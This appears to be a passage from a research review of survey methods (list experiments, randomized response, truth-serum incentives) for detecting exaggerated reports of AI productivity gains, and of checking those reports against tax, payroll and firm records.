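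Weekly use explains only part of the gap. If the 408 were typical of weekly users and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the share among the surveyed workers would still be about 43%. But the histories go back as far as December 2022 and cover an average of almost 1,750 submissions per worker, only 1% of which involved help from ChatGPT. Someone who got help with one question in 2024 may well have forgotten it by 2026. The researchers also used a language model to decide which submissions had received help, and with so many submissions per worker, an occasional mistake could cause a non-user to be counted as a user.

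Nguyen and Goto found a different result when they surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, at a university where repeated cheating could lead to expulsion. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted having cheated with ChatGPT, but the list experiment estimated 23.7%. The gap of 14 points has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or almost twice as large. The two methods agreed on how many students intended to cheat in the future (22.5% directly and 21.6% by list), and students may have felt safer admitting that they planned to cheat than that they already had.

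The second result is also some evidence against carelessness as the explanation for the gap in past cheating. About a third of the students would have had to answer at random to produce the whole gap, and that would also have raised the list figure for future cheating by nearly ten points. The estimates for smaller groups are much less reliable. For example, Nguyen and Goto's figures imply that about −10% of newly enrolled women had cheated, which is impossible.

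### Managers and opinions their employer approves of

The closest evidence on managers concerns diversity policies. *Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies* (Boring and Delfgaauw, 2024) surveyed 703 French and 921 American workers in industries such as finance and information technology. When asked directly, 71.9% of the French and 77.2% of the Americans agreed that diversity, equity and inclusion policies at work do more good than harm. The list experiment's estimates were about 18 points lower, at 53.4% and 59.0%. The two methods gave similar results for a harmless statement about having a Netflix subscription.

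Carelessness is unlikely to explain gaps this large, since at least two-thirds of respondents would have had to answer at random. Boring and Delfgaauw had also excluded the roughly 70% of people who failed at least one attention check. That failure rate is high enough to matter to anyone planning a list experiment on a commercial online panel.

Managers showed a larger bias than other staff. In France the gap was 32.5 points among managers and 7.2 among other staff, and in the United States the gaps were 27.9 and 10.7. Differences this large between managers and staff could still be due to chance, because each group contained only a few hundred people. Across four statements and two countries, managers had the larger bias in seven of eight comparisons, but only one difference was significant at the 10% level.

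Managers may similarly praise an AI programme that their employer supports. But whether a policy does good is a matter of opinion, while a manager who says her team settles more claims knows that her director could check. The French and American results are a reason to test managers' statements about AI, but they are a poor basis for correcting those statements.

### No list experiment on firms' AI gains

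As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a list experiment on firms' productivity gains from AI. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies the method to language models rather than people. There is therefore no direct estimate of how many executives would report a different gain if nobody could trace their answers.

Researchers running a list experiment should probably use the statement "AI has raised output per worker at my firm" rather than its negative. Boring and Delfgaauw cite evidence that the method works better when agreeing is the socially approved answer, as it would be where firms admire AI. The positive wording also spares executives from having to disagree with a negative. The risk of exposure would shift to executives who answer zero, since that would reveal that AI hadn't helped. To prevent this, at least one of the harmless statements should be true of almost every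 firm.

A list experiment might produce much the same figure as a direct question, since so many executives already report no gain when asked directly. A different figure wouldn't necessarily be closer to the truth, as a comparison with Ugandan tax records has shown for tax evasion.

Employees who are required to use AI would be better subjects for a list experiment. A clerk may not know how much AI has raised her output, but she knows whether she has sent it pointless queries to reach a target, and she could lose money by admitting it. If everyone answered, an employer with 5,000 office staff, like the Chinese medical-device company, could use a double list to estimate the share who had done so to within about 3.4 percentage points.

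## Randomized response, and how indirect questions fare against known records

Randomized response is another way to hide employees' answers. A coin or spinner determines what each person has to answer, and only that person sees the outcome. Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965. He thought people dodged interviewers' questions out of modesty, fear of seeming bigoted or "a reluctance to confide secrets to strangers", according to *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017). For the same number of respondents, randomized response usually gives a more precise estimate than a list experiment. But when researchers have checked the two methods against records, neither has reliably done better than a direct question.

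### Spinners, coins and birthdays

Suppose an employer has a usage target, and outside researchers want to know how many of its 1,000 office staff have sent the AI tool pointless queries to reach it. In Warner's design, each employee privately spins a spinner. With probability p it lands on "I have sent pointless queries to reach the target", and otherwise on "I have never done so". The employee says only whether the statement is true. If π is the share who have sent such queries, then

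share answering "true" = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

and therefore

π = (share answering "true" − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 396 employees answer "true", π is (0.396 − 0.3)/0.4, or 24%. The spinner can't be evenly balanced, because half the staff would then answer "true" whatever they had done.

Most later surveys use a simpler version with a forced answer. Each employee tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers the question truthfully if it lands tails. Half the staff say yes because of the coin, so

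share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × π

π = (share answering yes − 0.5) / 0.5

If 620 of the 1,000 say yes, π is (0.62 − 0.5)/0.5, or 24%. About 500 of them said yes because they tossed heads. The other 120 are 24% of the 500 or so who tossed tails.

Half the answers carry no information, which makes the estimate less precise:

standard error with the coin = √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000) / 0.5 = 3.1 percentage points

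standard error of a direct question = √(0.24 × 0.76/1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

The researchers would need about 5,200 employees to match the precision of a direct question put to 1,000, which is still better than most list experiments. For the 750 executives in the previous section's example, the coin method's 95% margin of error would be about 7 points, compared with 8.8 for a double list.

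The coin protects only people who say yes, because anyone who follows the rule and says no has never sent pointless queries. Saying yes still looks a little suspicious, since 240 of the 620 people who said it (39%) had sent them, compared with 24% of all staff. A nervous employee can therefore protect herself by saying no whatever the coin shows. If one employee in ten did this, the estimate would fall from 24% to about 12%, and if one in five did, it would fall slightly below zero.

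Researchers also have to make the embarrassing answer the forced one. If the question is whether AI has raised output per worker, and the employer admires AI, the embarrassing answer is "no". Respondents who flip heads should then be told to say "no", because if they were told to say "yes", anyone who said "no" would be revealing their real answer.

The crosswise version avoids forced answers. Employees see two questions together, such as whether they have sent pointless queries and whether their mother was born between January and March. They say only whether their two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. If q is the share of people whose mothers were born in those months, then

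share answering "same" = q × π + (1 − q) × (1 − π)

This is Warner's formula with a birthday in place of the spinner. If q is 25% and 630 employees answer "same", π is again 24%. Neither answer is an obvious way for employees to protect themselves. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019) also mention this advantage in *Pouring water into wine*. But careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as they do in a list experiment with one sensitive item. If nobody had sent pointless queries and one employee in ten picked an answer at random, the estimate would be 5%.

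### Managers who hardly ever say yes

The World Bank has used the coin version in surveys of business managers. In Nigeria in 2007 and 2009, interviewers asked managers whether they had ever underpaid business taxes, unfairly dismissed an employee for personal reasons, or done five other things they might not want to admit. After each question, managers tossed a coin out of the interviewer's sight and then answered. The survey also included three milder questions, such as whether they had ever been late for work on purpose, so that wary managers could sometimes say yes without admitting much.

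Asking several such questions shows whether people follow the rule. A manager who has done none of the seven things should still say yes whenever she tosses heads, so her chance of saying no to all seven is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. If 30% of managers had done each thing, the chance would be about 1 in 1,550. Yet Clarke (2012) reports in *Do reticent managers lie during firm surveys?* that 13.3% of the Nigerian managers said no every time. Omar Azfar and Peter Murrell, who developed this test, call such managers reticent. At most one in 17 of them could have followed the rule and tossed seven tails.

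Too many managers also said no six times, and Clarke thinks 20 to 30% were reticent to some degree. Some of them may have had nothing to hide. An honest manager might dislike saying yes to something she hasn't done, ignore the coin and truthfully answer no seven times.

In an earlier paper, Clarke found that reticent managers in Nigeria also reported more productive firms. They may exaggerate their firms' performance to look good, just as they deny misconduct to look good. But they may also run better firms. A manager with a reputation for honesty could find it easier to strike deals where courts are weak. Or success may make managers guarded, because a profitable firm has more to lose if tax inspectors or corrupt officials notice it.

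Clarke tried to separate these explanations by looking at wages, which both managers and their workers reported. Managers who gave one more "no" reported wages about 1% higher. Their workers didn't report higher wages, but the workers' figures were too imprecise to rule out a 1% difference.

Clarke's stronger evidence comes from differences between interviewers, some of whom consistently got more "no" answers than others. He used the answers each interviewer got from other managers to predict how reticent a manager would be. By this method, one more "no" raised the wages that managers reported by 13 to 14%, while the workers' reports ruled out an increase above about 5%. The method works only if interviewers affect reported wages only through reticence. An interviewer who mostly visited prosperous towns would break that condition, but the workers in those towns should then have reported higher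 wages too. Exaggeration is therefore the most likely explanation for the wage gap. It is also a reasonable guess for the productivity gap, though Clarke had no second report of productivity to compare.

A central bank could add such questions to a survey about AI and compare the gains that reticent executives report with those that others report. If the reticent group reported much larger gains than executives at firms of similar size in similar industries, that would be a warning sign of exaggeration, but it wouldn't be proof without a second source like Clarke's workers.

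### Adjusting an estimate for reticence

Kraay and Murrell (2016), in *Misunderestimating Corruption*, go further and use the coin questions to correct the answers to a direct question about bribery. They assume that a share r of respondents are reticent, and that these people give a false "no" with probability h whenever the honest answer is yes. A share g of the reticent have done the sensitive act, compared with k × g of the candid, where k is between zero and one. The share who admit the act when asked directly is then

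r × g × (1 − h) + (1 − r) × k × g

and the share who say yes to a coin question is

r × 0.5 × (1 + g) × (1 − h) + (1 − r) × 0.5 × (1 + k × g)

Two equations can't determine four unknowns. Kraay and Murrell get two more equations from how much the number of yes answers varies between people and how closely those answers track the answer to the direct question. For example, if many people say no to every question, h must be high.

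In a Peruvian survey, 19% of firms said that businesses like theirs made informal payments to officials. Kraay and Murrell's adjusted figure is roughly three times as high. Their estimates imply that about 56 of every 100 respondents were reticent. Around 50 of those 56 had experience of such payments, but only 12 admitted it. Of the 44 candid respondents, 7 had such experience and said so. In household surveys in nine Asian countries, the adjustment raised reported corruption by a factor of 1.7 on average, but by only 20% in some countries.

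The size of the correction depends on strong assumptions. The model uses the same values of g and k for every question, so it assumes that paying a bribe is exactly as common as cheating on taxes or unfairly dismissing someone. It also counts people who misunderstood the coin instructions as reticent. The model didn't fit the data at all for two other countries, Afghanistan and the Philippines. The Peruvian result is good evidence that direct answers understate bribery, but the factor of three is much less certain.

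Forecasters shouldn't apply such a factor to AI, because the model corrects for people's denials, not for executives' overstated claims of productivity gains. To use it, researchers would have to ask executives about something they might deny, such as having given investors a figure for AI's benefits that the executives themselves didn't believe.

### Ugandan firms and their tax records

An indirect question hides each person's answer from researchers, so they can't compare it with a record. They can instead use the records to divide respondents into those who did what the question asks about and those who didn't, then apply the list or coin formula to each group separately. A perfect method would give 100% for the first group and 0% for the second.

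Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, did this for tax compliance among small and medium-sized businesses in Kampala, Uganda. They linked the records of the two tax authorities the firms were liable to, and surveyed 1,460 firms in late 2023 and another 1,923 a year later. Interviewers first checked that they had the right firm, and in 87% of cases they spoke to the person who knew most about its taxes. They also read out a standard explanation of the rules, because an owner who doesn't know she has missed a filing can honestly deny it.

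The table applies the error rates in Bursztyn and colleagues' review to 1,000 firms, 430 of which had failed to comply, the same share as in the sample.

| | Direct question | List experiment | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant firms that the method missed | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| Compliant firms that it wrongly counted | 5% | 16% | 27% |
| Non-compliant firms counted, of 430 | 65 | 108 | 151 |
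| Compliant firms wrongly counted, of 570 | 29 | 91 | 154 |
| Estimated rate of non-compliance | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| Firms classified correctly | 60% | 59% | 57% |

The second row gives the false positive rate, or the share of compliant firms that a method counts as non-compliant. For the list experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues put it at about 18% in their text and 16% in their table, and the lower figure fits the overall estimate slightly better. (A footnote divides false reports by all reports of evasion instead, but by that definition the direct question's rate would be about 30%, not 5%.)

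Both indirect methods got more non-compliant firms to admit that they hadn't paid their taxes, but they also produced many more false admissions. As the last row shows, randomized response was right 57% of the time, no better than assuming that every firm had paid.

The confusion may partly reflect how the researchers asked. In their experiment registry entry, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda*, Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent (2025) list a negated wording as the original and assign about 90% of firms in the second survey to it. People easily make mistakes when agreeing with a negative statement. In that survey, Markhof and colleagues found that slightly more complicated questions caused many more errors, and that reversing a question changed how people answered. Interviewers also differed in how carefully they worked. Firms whose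 staff are more used to surveys might make fewer mistakes.

### A higher estimate can be a worse one

More than half of the 21-point difference between the direct question (9%) and randomized response (30%) came from compliant firms' answers, and only about nine points came from additional non-compliant firms admitting evasion. A researcher without tax records would have seen only the estimates of 9%, 20% and 30%. She would probably have chosen 30%, reasoning that people under-report tax evasion and that the highest figure must therefore reflect the most honest answers.

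Someone who wants only the overall rate might still prefer the randomized response estimate of 30%, since the true rate was 43%, but that advantage depends on non-compliance being common. If only 10% of the firms had been non-compliant and the error rates had stayed the same, randomized response would have given 28% and the direct question 6%. The randomized response estimate would have barely changed, even though the true rate was much lower. A survey using this method could therefore find that many managers exaggerate AI's benefits even if very few do.

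The usual statistical checks would not have given reliable warning either. Markhof and colleagues found that the differences between methods were about ten times the standard errors of any one method. They recommend using several methods and combining the results in a model that treats the disagreement as part of the uncertainty. This would give a suitably wide range, but it can't remove an error that all the methods share. The four methods they compared, including one that paid for truthful answers, averaged 17%.

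The same thing happened with voting, a less serious matter than tax. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had voted in the 2017 elections, both directly and with a list experiment, and then checked the official records.

| | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
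|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voters counted as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |
| Voters counted as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The list experiments didn't make non-voters more honest. False claims among them appeared to increase, though this could be due to chance. Overall, the lists classified 7 to 8% fewer people correctly than the direct questions did, even though both lists passed the standard checks and gave estimates of non-voting closer to the population rate.

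Inattention seems to be part of the reason. In London, 12% of respondents answered the list question unusually fast and soon afterwards couldn't correctly recall its first or last item. The list was much less accurate for them than for everyone else.

Kuhn and Vivyan's model suggests when a list is worth the trouble. Let π be the share of people who have something to hide, d the share of those people who deny it when asked directly, and c the share of all respondents who answer a list at random. A direct question misclassifies π × d of the sample. If the list persuades everyone else to be honest, it misclassifies c/2, because random answers are wrong half the time on average. The list is therefore more accurate if

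π × d > c/2

Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that c could be as high as 14% in their surveys, which makes the right-hand side 7%. Suppose half of the employees who have sent pointless queries would deny it. If 30% of staff had sent them, a direct question would misclassify 15% of staff, so the list would be better. If 10% had, it would misclassify only 5%, so the direct question would be better.

This rule favors the list question. Even though a direct question in Uganda misclassified about 37% of firms because evaders could deny evading, the list question wasn't much more accurate, because it missed three-quarters of the evaders too.

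### Why a coin can make people more guarded

Randomized response can even produce lower estimates than a direct question. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments for *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* and found that people worried that innocent answers would look like admissions. An employee who has never sent a pointless query has to say that she has if her coin lands heads, and she may not trust her employer to take the coin toss into account.

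In one experiment, 23% of participants had lied about where they were. The direct question gave an estimate of 19% and randomized response gave −26%, according to Bursztyn and colleagues' table. If a fair coin decided who had to say yes regardless of the truth, an estimate of −26% would mean only 37% of people said yes, when at least half should have.

The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when John and colleagues merely described it that way. This supports their explanation, because people don't mind being wrongly credited with good behaviour. Distrust of the method is also widespread. In another study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, fewer than 23% of people who used randomized response believed it made them completely anonymous, although more than 79% said they understood the instructions.

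The crosswise version should reduce this fear, since it never forces anyone to say yes. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested it and two other versions on about 6,150 people who had played online dice games in which they could cheat to win two dollars. In one game, 90% of cheaters denied cheating when asked directly, and the crosswise version reduced this to 72%. But it counted 11% of honest players as cheaters, compared with none for the direct question. The other versions didn't reduce misreporting, and no version did better overall than asking directly.

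The best result for randomized response comes from a study of people who had all committed social security fraud. Only 25% admitted it to an interviewer who asked directly, and 19% on a computer, compared with 43% and 49% under two versions of randomized response. This suggests that the method can help when people fear punishment. But the study included no innocent people, so it can't show how many of them the method would have wrongly counted as guilty. A 2005 review that Clarke cites found a much smaller average benefit, with under-reporting falling from about 45% to 38%.

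### Which method suits which respondent

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on what respondents are trying to protect. The table applies their advice to the people in earlier examples, with some changes to reflect the validation results.

| Respondent | What she may be protecting | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who padded her queries | Her pay | List experiment run by outsiders, beside a direct question | Needs thousands of people; careless answers |
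| Manager praising a programme her employer supports | Her reputation | Confidential online form | She may not trust the promise |
| Finance chief who approved the AI budget | Her self-image | Forgiving wording, or a question about similar firms | Wording can suggest an answer; she may misjudge other firms |
| Programmer who misjudges his speed | Nothing | Timed tasks | Expensive, and covers few kinds of work |

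Bursztyn and colleagues would consider randomized response for the clerk if she could follow complicated instructions. The list seems safer, because an innocent clerk never has to say anything that sounds like an admission. Either method needs a practice question. Researchers could also include a second list or coin question about something nobody in the sample has done, such as working for a company that doesn't exist. If the estimate for that item is 8% instead of zero, respondents are making mistakes, and a gap of that size on the real question is weak evidence.

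The manager may need only more privacy, such as that of an online form instead of an interview, though a long assurance of anonymity can backfire. If an interview is necessary, using an interviewer the respondent knows may help. *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers*, an experiment with small business owners in Uganda, found that owners gave more socially desirable answers to new interviewers than to those who had surveyed them before. A central bank that phones the same executives every few months could easily assign each of them the same interviewer every time.

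Privacy doesn't correct for the finance chief's wish to believe that the money was well spent. A survey could introduce the question with "Some firms have seen gains from AI and others have not" to make it easier to admit to gaining nothing. Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping such introductions under 25 words and avoiding moral language. The evidence that these introductions work is mixed. Kuhn and Vivyan's direct questions both mentioned that many people hadn't managed to vote, but more than a quarter of non-voters still claimed that they had.

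Forgiving wording can also create a new bias, since an executive who reads that many firms have gained nothing may be more inclined to report no gain. A random half of the panel should therefore get the plain question. If the two halves give similar answers, either self-image matters little or the wording doesn't overcome it. If they differ, the researchers know that wording affects the answers, but not which half is closer to the truth.

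Paying people for honest answers is hard when nobody knows the truth. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets around this by asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

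The average is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of managers answer that AI hasn't helped, but the average prediction was 20%. Each of those managers scores ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and each of the other 70% scores ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so a manager who believes AI hasn't helped should expect that answer to be more common than predicted, and therefore expects to score highest by telling the truth.

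John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed over 2,000 psychologists and found that incentives to tell the truth increased admissions of dubious research practices, especially the least defensible ones. They had no records to show whether the extra admissions were true. In Uganda, where there were records, Bayesian truth serum raised the estimate of non-compliance only from 9% to 10% and classified slightly fewer firms correctly than the direct question did.

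A small payment is also unlikely to sway a chief executive whose bonus depends on the share price, or a supervisor who is afraid of losing a clerk. It might persuade people with less at stake to think harder, particularly if the researchers can check the answer. The insurer's managers, for example, could earn a bonus for correctly estimating how much the number of claims settled per paid hour had changed since the AI tool arrived. They would still have to judge how much of that change was due to AI, and researchers couldn't tie a payment to that judgment without a comparison group.

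## Checking claims against administrative data

Researchers could tell which Ugandan firms had lied because the tax authorities had recorded what the firms did, but there is no such record of how much AI has added to a firm's output. Administrative data, such as tax, payroll and company accounts, show how sales, staff and pay changed for all reasons combined, so researchers have to work out how much of the change came from AI. The data are still a valuable check because an executive's enthusiasm for AI doesn't change past payroll figures.

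### Comparing reports with records

Triangulation means comparing measures whose errors have different causes. Suppose researchers know each firm's reported gain, r, and the change in its output per worker according to its accounts, m. Neither is the true gain, g:

r = a + k × g + u

m = c + g + e

Executives add a fixed amount a, stretch the true gain by a factor k, and make random errors u. In the accounts, c is the growth that firms would have had without AI, and e covers everything else that affects a firm's productivity, such as losing a customer. The researchers regress m on r, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts the measured change from the reported gain. If g, u and e are unrelated to one another,

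slope = k × Var(g) / (k² × Var(g) + Var(u))

intercept = average m − slope × average r

where Var is the variance. The table shows what they would find if the true gain averaged 2% and firms would have grown by 1% without AI.

| How executives answer | Average reported gain | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2% | 1 | 1% |
| Two points too high | 4% | 1 | −1% |
| Double the true gain | 4% | 0.5 | 1% |
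| Right on average, with random errors that vary as much as the true gains | 2% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Pure guesswork | Any | 0 | 3% |

A slope of 0.5 could mean that executives report double their actual gains or that their answers are noisy. Researchers can use the intercept to tell which, but only if they know how fast the firms would have grown without AI, which they usually estimate from firms that don't use it. If AI users are better run and would have grown by 2% anyway, doubling also gives an intercept of 2% and looks like noise. Asking the same executives again a month later would help separate the two explanations, because random errors would change but a habit of doubling wouldn't.

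The regression can't show whether executives exaggerate deliberately or believe what they report. To separate the two, researchers need a third measure, such as a confidential survey. Suppose executives report an average gain of 5% in public and 4% in the survey, and the records show 3%. If executives report what they believe in the survey, deliberate exaggeration adds one percentage point and misperception adds the other.

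All of this assumes that errors in the reports are unrelated to errors in the records. Suppose the furniture maker wins a large hotel order, its sales per worker rise by 10%, and the finance chief credits AI with a tenth of the increase. If AI had done nothing at any firm and every executive reasoned this way, reported gains would still predict measured changes perfectly, with a slope of 10, as if executives were understating AI's benefits tenfold. Forecasts are less vulnerable to this problem because executives are less likely to credit AI with sales from an order that hasn't arrived yet.

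Nobody appears to have run this regression for AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) summarizes 44 recent studies of firms. The studies that use accounts or official registers link that data to whether a firm uses or develops AI, not to the gains its managers report.

### Danish workers and their payroll records

The most thorough comparison of survey answers about AI with official records is a study of workers, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). It took place in Denmark, where the national statistics office can write to every resident's digital mailbox. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 from some 7,000 workplaces answered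 each time. They then matched the respondents to monthly payroll records through December 2024.

Only about a fifth of those invited replied, so keen AI users might have been overrepresented. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this by randomly varying the reward for taking part. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer, a larger reward should have drawn in people with different habits, but the size of the reward didn't noticeably change the findings.

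An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reported that 83% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use had used one for work, compared with 47% of those whose employers didn't. The 2026 version separates encouragement from other kinds of support.

| What the employer did | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
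| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

These figures compare workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation, but employers didn't choose their policies at random. A firm with many keen AI users may be more likely to encourage AI use.

In the 2025 version, Danish users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, less than the 3.8% that Korean users reported and about half the 5.4% in the first American survey. About 85% of the Danish users said they put the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks, whereas Suh and Oh concluded that Korean workers mostly took the time as leisure. Some Danes may have been reluctant to tell a government agency that they spent the saved time on breaks.

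Time spent on other tasks doesn't necessarily raise output either. In the 2026 version, 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described were checking AI's work or making sure that its use was ethical and followed the rules. Some teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, now had to detect homework that AI had written.

Simply comparing the earnings of chatbot users and non-users in the payroll records would be misleading. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers didn't, and users without encouragement earned 4% more, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT appeared. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing how the groups' earnings changed after November 2022.

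They found no effect on earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. (The 2025 version excluded effects above 1%, but its records stopped in June 2024.) Even workers who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable change in earnings. The method could detect some changes, since it showed that users had become more likely to change occupations.

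The workers' answers about their pay agreed with the records. 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is mildly reassuring about their other answers, because it suggests they weren't crediting AI with every kind of benefit.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their total hours by more than 2% either. The share of early-career workers fell in several of the occupations, but it fell about as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use. An executive who says AI has let her firm employ fewer juniors may be right, but in Denmark such firms were too few, or their cuts too small, to show up in the averages.

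### Why earnings can't settle the question

Suppose the insurer's clerks settle 5% more claims per paid hour because of AI. If their pay and hours stay the same, the whole gain goes into profits or lower premiums and doesn't appear in payroll records. The insurer may see no reason to pay more, since any replacement could use the same tool. A clerk might also accept the same pay because the work has become easier. A teacher's pay may be set by a collective agreement that isn't tied to how fast she marks essays.

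In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, a time saving of 2.8% would raise earnings by 0.1 to 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect, so the records would look the same whether or not the time savings were real. The null result is evidence against large pay rises or job cuts at workplaces that adopted chatbots, but it doesn't refute the reported savings.

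The 3 to 7% figure also depends partly on workers' own reports. If they reported saving twice as much time as they actually did, the correct share would be 6 to 14%.

Company accounts would be a better test, because they record revenue as well as staff. But Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial data only up to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

### Linking firms' answers to their own records

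Studies that use firms' records must account for the possibility that better firms adopt AI first. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and found that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. Large plants and those with more structured management were more likely to use it, and such plants might well have grown faster without AI. The bias can also go the other way. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* suggests that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

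*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, linked plants' answers for 2017 and 2021 to Census records of their performance. Plants that used more AI had lower total factor productivity at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use, after allowing for differences such as size, other technology and management. The researchers also used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should affect its productivity in no other way. They chose whether a lack of AI expertise had held the plant back, and estimated a loss of about 44%.

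That figure applies only to plants whose decision depended on having the expertise. McElheran and her co-authors don't present it as an average, and it would be hard to believe as one. Plants with AI experts may also differ from others in ways that affect productivity. The smaller estimate is more useful, though it could still reflect unmeasured differences.

The losses were temporary at some plants. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. This comparison includes only plants that survived, so it may overstate the gains.

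The early losses are better evidence for a productivity J-curve than the finance executives' forecasts. They also seem to be real, rather than just investment that the accounts omit, because unfinished goods piled up and older plants abandoned management practices that had worked. If the firms most committed to AI report the largest gains while their output temporarily falls, the regression of administrative records on reported gains could have a negative slope even if the executives are right about the long run.

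Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, found some evidence of gains from AI in Irish official data on firms from 2013 to 2024. They matched AI users with non-users that had been about equally likely to adopt it, then compared how the two groups' productivity changed. The average gains were small, took time to appear and soon faded. They were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security, or that automated whole workflows. Matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data, so a firm that had just hired an excellent manager could still be paired with one that hadn't.

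Calvino and Fontanelli (2026) used a 2018 survey linked to official registers to compare French firms that developed their own AI with firms that bought it. According to Castellacci, the developers' higher productivity remained after the researchers accounted for which kinds of firms choose AI, but the buyers' did not. Most firms in today's surveys are more like the buyers because they use tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

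| Study | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish payrolls to December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours; averages above 2% excluded |
| McElheran and colleagues | US manufacturing plants | TFP 1.33% lower at first; later growth about 2% higher in younger plants |
| Siedschlag and Duran | Irish firms, 2013–2024 | Small, delayed and short-lived gains on average |
| Calvino and Fontanelli | French firms, 2018 | Gains for developers of AI, not clearly for buyers |

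The American and French survey answers predate ChatGPT and concern older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts demand or spots faulty products. They show how to link surveys to records, but they can't confirm or refute what executives say about generative AI in 2026.

### How many firms it takes

A firm's productivity varies a good deal from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 20%, a gain of 1% is very hard to see. The number of firms needed in each of two equal groups, one with AI and one without, is

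n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For an effect of 1%, n is 2 × 7.84 × 400, or about 6,300 firms per group.

| True difference in productivity growth | Firms needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 250 |
| 2% | about 1,600 |
| 1% | about 6,300 |
| 0.4% | about 39,000 |

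The executives in the four-country survey reported an average gain of 0.29%. If the firms that didn't use AI gained nothing, the average gain among those that did was about 0.4%. Even with accounts for all 6,000 firms, researchers couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1.6%. If they compared one half of the S&P 500 with the other, the smallest difference they could detect would be about 5%, so the lack of a clear link between AI and revenue per employee at those companies is little evidence about whether AI produces gains of 1 or 2%.

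The number of firms needed may be higher, because AI can make productivity less predictable. Castellacci cites a 2025 study by Fontanelli and others in which French firms that used AI, especially those that bought it, had more volatile productivity growth. Comparing firms within the same industry would reduce the noise. If industry and size explained half the variance, researchers would need half as many firms.

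Assuming the same standard deviation, the Census Bureau's survey of manufacturers is large enough to detect a difference of about 0.8%. But a large sample doesn't correct for the bias that arises if better firms adopt AI first.

The regression of records on reports needs fewer firms because it uses the size of each claim. If reported gains have a standard deviation of three points, about 350 firms are enough to distinguish accurate reports (a slope of one) from uninformative ones (a slope of zero). Distinguishing accurate reports from doubled ones takes about 1,400. If researchers had the accounts of all 734 finance executives' firms, they could probably tell whether the reports contained any information, but not whether they were double the true gains. The result would depend heavily on the few firms that claimed the largest gains, so researchers should check whether it changes without them.

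### What national productivity figures can show

National statistics cover the whole economy and don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. In his Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson calculates that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, so growth was still above its 2010s rate but not speeding up.

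The national figures are compatible with AI accounting for much of the extra 0.7 points a year or almost none of it. The estimate based on workers' time savings in August 2026 is a little under half a point a year, if workers turned all the saved time into output. American executives in the four-country survey reported a total gain of 0.24% over three years, or less than a tenth of a point a year.

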